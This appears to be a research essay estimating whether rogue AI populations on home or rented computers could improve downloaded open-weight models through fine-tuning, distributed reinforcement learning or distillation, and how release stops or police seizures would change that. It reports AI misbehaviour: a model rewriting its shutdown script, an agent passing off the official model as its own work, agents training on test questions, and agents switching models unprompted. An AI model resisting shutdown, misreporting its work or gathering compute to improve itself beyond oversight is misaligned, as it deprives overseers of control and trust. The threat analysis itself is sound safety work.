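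The best argument that better algorithms would favour the population is that small experiments need little compute and are easy to spread across many computers. A gaming card running at 20% of its rated speed could do one of Patel and Han's 10^19-FLOP training runs in about six days. Ten thousand such cards could do more than 50,000 of these runs a month, without fast connections between them. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, GPUs that were already several generations old.

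But small experiments are bad at finding methods whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods can look unimpressive in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. A population could run 50,000 small tests and discard the one idea that would have improved a large model. It could look for ideas whose benefits grow steadily from one model size to the next, but it would then need larger experiments to check that the trend continued.

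AI agents also seem to be best at the kind of research where the possible gains are smallest. According to company tests that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, they often fail at complex debugging but generally beat humans given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems. One such problem is making training code run faster on a given chip. In Pluralis-8B's training run, the machines ran at about 22% of their rated speed, so even perfect code could have made them at most about 4.5 times as fast. A gain of that size would be valuable to a population already close to break-even, but wouldn't be enough for one with a 100-fold shortfall.

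### Competing with other AI researchers

The companies have AI workers too, and often better ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A rough estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues implies that each additional index point lets a copy of a model do 16–35% more research. With an 8-point lead, one copy of a lab's model would do as much research as 3 to 11 copies of the download. The estimate draws on studies of older models and assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

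The makers of open-weight models are easier to compete with than the leading labs, but they can use a new model before anyone can download it. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of Moonshot's work on speeding up GPU code. Rogue AIs running on K2.5 at the time would have been competing against K3, Moonshot's staff and its much larger supply of GPUs. Academics and hobbyists can also use the same downloadable models to work on the same problems, and they publish much of what they find.

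How much AI labour has sped up research is also uncertain, even at the labs. In surveys, technical workers and AI company staff report productivity gains of between 1.4 and 4 times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page, suggests another explanation for the faster progress of Anthropic's models since late 2025, which many people attribute to coding agents. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when OpenAI started using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. Agents were still too weak to explain that speed-up, and Anthropic may have had the same one later.

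Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, each additional index point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the gain per point had been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they thought it was rising. They stress that both figures are very uncertain.

If the figure passes 15%, a rogue population with a fixed number of computers might also keep improving faster and faster. But the labs would presumably reach that point first, and makers of open-weight models might follow soon after. To gain on them, the population would have to improve faster than they do, despite starting with a weaker model and running fewer experiments.

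### Research that helps only small trainers

A better way to combine the work of thousands of separate machines could favour a rogue population even if everyone knew about it. Training on home computers is less efficient than training in a company's single data centre, so this improvement would help the population much more than its competitors. In the break-even condition, it would raise the population's usable compute, C_r, without raising C_o.

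Better algorithms could greatly reduce the number of machines a rogue population needs. By the earlier calculation, the penalty for averaging many copies raises the number needed to match K2 in 30 days from 58,000 to 820,000. The population would also be well placed to study this problem, because it could test solutions on its own machines, while few other researchers can experiment with more than a few dozen copies at once.

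A rogue population might not need to do the research itself. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have produced a lot of work on decentralized training, partly because it helps them reuse older hardware and cope with failures. The population could use whatever they publish. But even if the penalty disappeared completely, it would need about 390,000 suitable machines to match K3 in 30 days.

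## What further training adds to a downloaded model

A population that starts from Kimi K3 doesn't have to match Moonshot's training run, because the weights it downloads are the result of that run. It only has to improve on them, and the improvement can be modest, such as making K3 better at one kind of job than the version everyone else can download.

Under the earlier condition, (v − 1) × L > f × T, further training needs a much smaller improvement to be worthwhile than training from scratch does. A population that trained from scratch on all its machines for three months, and then led for three months, needed a model that did twice as much useful work per copy. If it instead trains K3 further for two weeks on 5% of its machines, and finishes three months before a better model comes out, each copy has to become only 0.8% more useful. The population can also reuse its training data and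 practice tasks on the next model it downloads.

How much a small training run can add depends on the method and, even more, on what the model's makers have already done.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The training program raises the probability of the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of examples of the behaviour the trainer wants. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) showed that very few examples can be enough. The LessWrong commenter who thought Llama 3 405B had hidden abilities had the *s1* dataset in mind.

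The team collected 59,029 questions, many of them from mathematics competitions, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed most questions that smaller open models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 different fields. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on those 1,000 questions took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

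The team then raised the model's AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30, without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked it and added the word "Wait", which often made the model check its work.

The fine-tuning took about seven GPU-hours, or 10^19 FLOP, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts its cost at a few tens of dollars. Pretraining a model of that size on 400 tokens per parameter takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 250,000 times as much.

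The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 random ones gave a much worse model. The team's automatic grader marked nearly half of the chosen answers wrong, which suggests the examples taught the model to reason at length rather than teaching it new mathematics.

A rogue population couldn't expect the same gain from K3, because Moonshot has already trained K3 to reason at length. To get a similar gain, the population would have to find another skill that Moonshot left undeveloped.

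### Low-rank adapters

Changing every parameter of a model as large as K3 takes tens of terabytes of memory. A low-rank adapter avoids most of that. The training program leaves the downloaded weights as they are and trains a small addition to some or all of the model's weight matrices, the large grids of numbers that make up its layers:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. B could have 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they would contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many as W. The narrow dimension, here 16, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated a change the adapter can make.

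Adapters also save some arithmetic. Training normally takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 of which go to computing corrections to the parameters. If the model's original parameters stay fixed, training can skip nearly all of that work, which leaves about 4 FLOP. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to using adapters, gives a matching figure of about 67% of the usual compute.

The memory saving matters more to a rogue population. Full training of Kimi K2 needs about 17 terabytes of memory, but its weights fit in 520 gigabytes if they are kept fixed and stored at four bits each. So a population that rents a couple of servers to run K2 could probably fine-tune it on the same servers.

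In the original experiments, reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters worked as well as full training for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. An attempt at a task may provide little information beyond whether it succeeded, so the adapter doesn't have much to store. A large body of new facts would need a larger adapter.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered computers

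Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that has to pass tests. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the attempts:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The training program then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A population therefore can't use this method to teach a downloaded model a task it never completes, unless the population can first find easier versions of the task.

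In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used volunteers' computers for most of the work of further training QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. In each round, the volunteers' machines produced 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and coding problems and sent them to a central cluster. The cluster then updated the model's weights and sent them back to the volunteers' machines. Epoch AI counted more than 800 contributing nodes.

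Slow connections matter much less here than in pretraining. The machines don't have to exchange anything with each other, and they upload only text. New weights took 14 minutes on average to reach them, but they could keep working with old weights in the meantime. In tests on a much smaller model, weights up to four rounds old did no harm. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the central cluster. The penalty for averaging thousands of separately trained copies doesn't apply either, because only the cluster changes the weights.

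A population could use this arrangement with K3, but each copy of the model would need a group of about 50 gaming cards. The full weights take a day and a half to download on a home connection, so the population would have to send out adapters instead. The central cluster would also be an obvious target for investigators.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't report the total compute. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens and each round took half an hour, two weeks of training would have used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute for pretraining a model that size.

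The gains were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

On the same AIME test, INTELLECT-2 gained about a tenth as many points as s1 did without the "Wait" trick, using perhaps 3,000 times the compute. The team attributed the small gain to the extensive reinforcement learning Alibaba had already given QwQ. This suggests that a model like Kimi K3, which has also had a great deal of post-training, would be hard to improve.

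QwQ was also less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained base. The team suspected that each round of reinforcement learning makes a model harder to train further. If so, a heavily post-trained download might learn poorly. This is one of the few cases where training from scratch could be the better option. But if the makers had published an earlier checkpoint, a population could often train that instead.

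### A coding model built on Kimi K2.5

A company can afford to train a downloaded model much further. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor later confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

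Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's previous model had scored 44.2. These figures don't include a score for plain K2.5, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from Cursor's training and how much from the better base model.

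Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base, K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10^25, close to the central guess for K3's entire pretraining. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, and 85% of the total compute was Cursor's own, according to *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as rivalling Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

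| Further training | Starting model | Added compute (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining | Cost at $1 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10^19 | 0.0004% | $7 |
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | about 3 × 10^22 | about 1% | about $20,000 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1.7 × 10^25 | about 300% | about $12 million |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 3.3 × 10^25 | about 570% | about $23 million |

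If these figures are right, Cursor had enough compute to pretrain a model like K2.5 several times over and still chose to start from the download. That choice is the best real evidence that a population with plenty of GPUs would do the same. Cursor's case also shows that competing with the best closed models, even in one field, can take far more than a few cheap fine-tuning runs.

Newer open models had passed K2.5 on Epoch AI's index by April, but Cursor kept K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5 in May. A specialised model may therefore stay useful for longer than the few months between open releases.

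### Can agents do the training themselves?

People designed all of those training runs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work without human help. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 to raise a small pretrained model's score on a benchmark. The agent had internet access but no starter code or training data. The study used four pretrained models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and function calling (writing correctly formatted commands for software tools).

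The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced models with a weighted average score of 23.2%. The makers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Before the agents trained them, the models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% if the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from getting the models to answer in the right format.

Agents did better on narrow tasks. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The agent only had to raise one score, while Google was trying to make a model that was good at everything.

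Scores have risen since. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% when training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for Alibaba's official version. Kimi K3, which a rogue population could run without an account, reached 30.3%. The model it trained beat the official version on health advice, by 34.9% to 29.6%, but scored zero on function calling. Developers are also starting to train agents for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that gives these agents many practice tasks.

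A rogue population can also download the official versions for free, so further training is worthwhile only if the result is better than they are. The agents mostly produced models that were worse. In one run, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly and then submitted the official version as its own work. That broke the rules of the test, but a rogue population in the same position would be right to use the official version.

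Cheating could also mislead a population about its progress. Rank and colleagues' checks flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs, mostly because it had used test questions or close copies of them. A population that trusted scores inflated this way might switch thousands of copies to a model that was no better.

Agents did much better with many attempts and a well-protected test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory.

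The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it.

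Running 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, or at most $960 for five over 48 hours. A population could afford to run a similar search on any behaviour it could measure. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, K3 scored almost as well as Opus 4.8 with the same software, so relying on open models might not be much of a handicap.

But Chen and colleagues were changing how models behave, not trying to make them more capable. They rejected methods that significantly lowered general test scores, and they didn't let the agents copy answers from stronger models. Their results are good evidence that agents can change how a downloaded model behaves, but weaker evidence that they can make it more capable.

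### A better model for small machines

Agents on home computers have more to gain from further training, because they can't run the best downloadable models. They can use distillation to move some of a large model's ability into a small one, called the student.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, about a twentieth of R1's size, as the student. After training on 800,000 examples, the student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, according to figures that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. R1 scored 79.8% and Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7%, so the student closed 86% of the gap between them. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it closed only 58% of the gap.

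A population could rent three servers and run K3 as the teacher to write 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, which would take 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Even at only 5% of their rated speed, the servers would finish in about eight days and cost around $4,600 to rent. Training a student with 3 billion active parameters on those answers would take another 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Together, the two steps would use about 0.14% of the estimated compute for pretraining the small Qwen model from the earlier example.

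Matching gpt-oss-20b from scratch, by comparison, would take 26,000 home computers 90 days. A population of rogue AIs that wanted a better small model would almost certainly choose distillation. The gain might still be small, because Alibaba and other makers already distil their small models from larger ones. The population would have the best chance of improving skills that those makers don't care about or have deliberately left out of post-training.

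### Would a new model keep the population's goals?

A copy has the same weights as the original, so it should pursue much the same goals, but a new model might not. If a population hands its computers over to a more capable model, that model could use them for something else. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines the successor alignment problem as the one AIs must solve to build more capable AIs aligned to themselves.

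Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this problem would make most AIs capable of improving themselves decide against it. He applied the usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous to the AIs themselves. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Since nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goal they intend, an AI that builds a stronger AI is in much the same danger as the people who built the first AI.

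Training the new AI with the same rewards wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It then trains a stronger AI with the same rewards. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but it competes with the first AI for metal. The first AI also can't copy its real goal into the new one, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters in a form nobody can yet read.

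Salib expected AIs to understand this danger before they could do advanced AI research, and to be able to do that research before they could solve alignment. They would then have good reason to hold off on the research until they had solved alignment. He therefore predicted that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs had any influence over it.

The risk that a new model won't share a rogue population's goals depends on where the model comes from. Strangers trained the best new download for their own customers. A model the population trained from scratch could also have unexpected goals, even though the population chose the data and rewards. Training the population's existing model a little further probably changes it least. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that building a successor with the same goals isn't deeply different from keeping one's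 own goals over time.

A population that cared enough about its goals might therefore keep training an old model even after a better one became available. This is one of the few good reasons to use a model worse than the best download. It isn't a reason to train from scratch, because the population would know no more about the new model's goals than about those of any unfamiliar model.

Several people doubt that the problem would stop AIs from improving themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI could start by building a successor only slightly more capable than itself, a problem much like the one its human developers faced. truepath suspects in *truepath's shortform* that extending one's own abilities is much easier to do safely than creating a new kind of mind.

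Small changes to an agent's goals can add up, though. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows in a theoretical model that an agent who chooses its actions imperfectly can lose its original goals exponentially fast as it modifies itself. If each change preserved 95% of what an agent cared about, less than half would be left after 14 changes. A population that switched models at every major release could make that many changes in a few years.

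An AI might also accept the risk. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. A rogue AI that expects people to shut it down soon has even less to lose, since a somewhat unreliable successor could still serve its goals better than no successor.

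Salib's argument is about what a single careful AI would do, but a rogue population could contain many kinds of AI. Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* that selection would act on goals as well as abilities. If 99% of agents refused a better model and 1% accepted it, the 1% might earn more money, take over more computers and eventually outnumber the rest. Salib thought AIs might be able to agree not to improve themselves, partly because there would be few of them at first. Such an agreement seems much less likely to work among thousands of agents with different instructions.

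Current agents show little sign of such caution. The agents at Irregular switched models without instruction, although using another model for a task is much less drastic than handing over control. Concern about goals would probably slow some agents without stopping the whole population.

### Knowledge that the download lacks

Further training is much better at bringing out what a model already knows than at adding new knowledge. After fine-tuning on the s1 examples, Qwen gained 23 points in competition mathematics but fewer than 8 on the science questions. In Rank and colleagues' tests, almost all the agent-trained models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option science test. Making a model think for longer doesn't reliably help with questions that depend on knowledge either, as the title of *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive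 Tasks Yet* (2025) suggests. Although a model can reason its way to a proof, it can't work out the date of a treaty it has never read about.

Developers can use this limit deliberately by filtering text on dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, which leaves much less for further training to bring out. If they only train a finished model to refuse certain requests, the knowledge is still in its weights.

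Teaching a model a large subject that was left out of its training data could take far more compute than changing its behaviour. Suppose Moonshot had left all Portuguese text out of K2's training data, and that this text would have made up 1% of the total. Training K2 on the missing 155 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as s1's fine-tuning. At $1 per GPU-hour that is only about $21,000, so the compute wouldn't stop a well-funded population. The population would also have to find the text, which is easy for Portuguese but could be hard for a specialised subject, and keep the model from getting worse at other things while it learned.

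A narrower subject would need less text, and a population might need only part of it. Agents can also look up some facts while they work, although that is a poor substitute for the understanding gained from reading a whole field's literature. Filtering therefore makes a download less useful to a rogue population, but not useless.

Even if the downloaded model was trained on heavily filtered data, training a new one from scratch is unlikely to be worthwhile. The rogue AIs would need the same missing text they would use to train the downloaded model further, plus trillions of tokens about everything else.

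## What changes if open releases stop

So far, the rogue population has been able to download steadily better models, and each one has raised the target for a self-trained model. If companies stopped publishing weights, there would be no new models to download, but the existing ones would stay in circulation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of these models, says that people can adapt a download, rename it and build it into other products, so the copies are hard to trace.

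If open releases stopped in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro or a close rival would therefore remain the best open-weight model, and rogue AIs would have a fixed level of performance to beat.

### Catching up with a fixed target

Suppose the training methods available to the population become *g* times as efficient each year, and its computers stay the same. The population breaks even when C_r × *g*^*t*, its effective compute after *t* years, equals C_o, the compute behind the last open release. This gives the same formula as for how far behind a small trainer would be:

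t = ln(C_o / C_r) / ln(g)

With a 100-fold shortfall, the population needs about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and 2 years if it grows tenfold.

A population that is 4.2 years behind can therefore match today's best download in 4.2 years whether or not companies keep publishing. Much better downloads will be available by then if releases continue, but today's model will still be the best one if they stop. So a stop would let the population break even without training any faster, while leaving it with an ageing model until then. Reaching break-even this way wouldn't mean that rogue AIs were more capable than they would have been if releases had continued.

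The 26,000 home computers that could match OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b in 90 days would supply about 1/36 of K3's estimated pretraining compute in that time. If efficiency triples each year, making up the shortfall would take 3.3 years, and each doubling of the shortfall would add seven or eight months. The extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro might add about that much time, though the amount of training is undisclosed.

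The formula gives the earliest plausible date, because the population could instead spend the same compute on training the old download further. If effective compute simply adds up, the further-trained download would have twice the effective compute of the self-trained model at break-even. Two years later, with efficiency still tripling each year, the population's own compute would be equivalent to nine times C_o, and starting from the download would add only 11%. By then, the drawbacks of the download's outdated design could easily outweigh that gain. A long stop in open releases is therefore one of the few situations in which training from scratch might beat further training.

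### If research dries up or the computers change hands

Companies that stop publishing weights might also stop publishing methods, which would lower *g*. The population's own computers matter as well. If its usable compute changes by a factor of *r* each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(C_o / C_r) / ln(g × r)

The table applies it to a population with a 100-fold shortfall.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Yearly change in the population's compute (r) | Years to break-even |
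|---|---|---|
| 10 times | none | 2.0 |
| 3 times | doubles | 2.6 |
| 3 times | none | 4.2 |
| none | doubles | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | none | 11.4 |
| 3 times | halves | 11.4 |
| 3 times | falls to a third | never |

Research would probably decline gradually. If efficiency tripled for one more year and then grew only 1.5-fold a year, break-even would take 9.7 years. Academics would presumably keep publishing, and the population could make some discoveries itself, so *g* is unlikely to fall to 1.

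Repeated seizures of the population's computers would do more than a single raid. If the police removed 90% of the computers once, they would delay break-even by 2.1 years at *g* = 3. If they removed two-thirds of the remaining computers every year, the population would never break even.

Some new methods would also improve the old downloadable model. Long after Meta released Llama 3 405B, people found ways to make it reason using little compute, and the same could happen to K3.1 Pro. If further training multiplied K3.1 Pro's effective compute by 1.5 each year, a population with *g* = 3 would narrow the gap by a factor of only 2 each year and would need 6.6 years to close it.

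### Whether China will stop the releases

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the most obvious way for releases to stop is a decision by the Chinese government. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and openness. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating this as an unconditional endorsement. Xi spoke next about security and control, and he ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so officials evidently didn't see that release as an unacceptable risk.

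Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese authorities' minds, because they already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests might, and that possibility looks more serious than it did when Webster wrote in August. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A similar attack on Chinese banks might lead the authorities to reconsider.

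In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry says that companies that open-source a controlled technology would get a licence almost automatically, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). But the proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

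Six days later, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The process therefore seems to allow open releases for now, but it also gives officials a way to refuse one later.

### What the companies have to gain

Publishing weights is partly a way around a shortage of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it couldn't serve everyone. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own servers.

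This reason could weaken if the companies need more revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Rogue AIs could ignore a licence, but a company that wants to charge for its best model might eventually decide not to publish it.

American chip controls could either increase or reduce open releases by Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers itself, which gives it more reason to let others run its model, but it can also do less training, so it has less to release. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time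 between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely.

People also disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. White House officials say Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge*, 2026). One official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

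*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90–99%. These defences are already a partial test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the White House says, the next Chinese models should fall further behind, unless their makers find another model to distill. Anthropic warned that distillers might move to less protected services.

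### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The clearest sign of a partial stop came on 3 December, when DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which weights to release. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and self-improvement.

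If a DeepSeek model is weaker than the best open one in an area, the company can publish it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but not the closed ones, DeepSeek must first reduce the risks, test the model without the safety filters on its own servers, and get approval from its ethics committee. If it matches the closed models, DeepSeek can publish it only with documented evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk.

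If every company adopted these rules and no committee approved anything, the best open model would never improve in those four areas, because companies could release only weaker models. In practice, the committees will probably approve many releases. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so it's hard to predict how strict the policy will be. The company also says it remains committed to open weights.

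The policy came roughly a week after Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safety filters and in 12% with them. The filters don't come with the weights, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for rogue AIs.

Constantin reports that Moonshot tried a narrower restriction, removing hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data before the open release. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The released version was still much better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3%. A rogue population can also often get what one company withholds by downloading another company's model. Moonshot found that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

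### The American debate is mostly about use

US officials were weighing procurement restrictions and security warnings as alternatives to banning Chinese models outright, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, says that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". As of October, the government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou. Congress was considering bills to keep their models, and software built on them, out of federal agencies and the military.

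None of this would affect a population of rogue AIs much. A rule about what the Pentagon may buy doesn't stop a Chinese company from uploading weights or an AI agent from downloading them. Even a complete American ban on using Chinese models would mainly affect people who obey the law.

American policy has also encouraged American companies to release open models. A bill that advanced in September would promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In August the White House left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing scheme, although it could include them later if they became more capable, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). In October the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters. If China stopped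 all its releases, companies like Reflection AI would still publish open models, though they might take a while to beat K3.1 Pro.

A full worldwide stop therefore looks unlikely in 2027. At least two rival governments would have to act, and both currently want their own open models to succeed. Companies are much more likely to delay their strongest models or hold some of them back.

### Slower, later or smaller releases

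Slower open releases do little to help a population of rogue AIs that is far behind the best open model. Suppose growth in that model's effective compute slows from ninefold every year to ninefold every two years. It still triples each year, so a population whose own effective compute also triples each year will never catch up.

A population already close to break-even would gain more from training its own model, because its lead would last longer. If it trains on all its machines for three months and then leads for three months, each copy must be twice as useful to make up for the lost work. With a year's lead, 25% more useful would be enough.

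A wider lag behind the closed models would act like a temporary freeze. Suppose open developers publish models four months behind the closed ones and decide to extend the lag to twelve. The best download would stay the same for eight months, then improve at its old rate. With efficiency tripling each year, the population could cut a 100-fold shortfall to 48-fold in that time. After that, its progress relative to the best download would depend on the same growth rates as before.

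Companies might also keep their large models private and publish only small ones. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, according to a TechNode headline, and models of about that size can run on a gaming graphics card. This policy would change very little for rogue AIs on home computers, because the best model they could download and run would keep improving.

Agents with rented servers could at first download nothing better than K3.1 Pro. But if small models kept catching up with the best ones within about a year, as they have before, small models would overtake K3.1 Pro in late 2027, and the best downloadable model would start improving again for all agents. Catching up might take longer, since on the index that Mozilla uses, the best model for a single GPU was 23 points below the top score in September, compared with 10 points for the best model for a single server.

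### Would a pause leave rogue AIs free to catch up?

In the 2024 LessWrong thread, Greenblatt worried mainly that rogue AIs might overtake the labs during a deliberate slowdown. Segerie agreed that the AIs could keep developing while the labs stood still.

Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue AIs. He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme during an imagined race between the US and China to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. He argued that if the two countries had the political will to end their race, they could deal with North Korea too.

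Greenblatt accepted that this reduced the risk, but thought it might be considerably harder to cut rogue AIs off completely than to slow down the labs. A human AI project needs employees, which makes it easier to track and shut down. He guessed that having quite powerful AIs in the wild would make a serious attempt to slow down about 20% less likely to work. If he meant a relative reduction, a 50% chance of success would fall to 40%.

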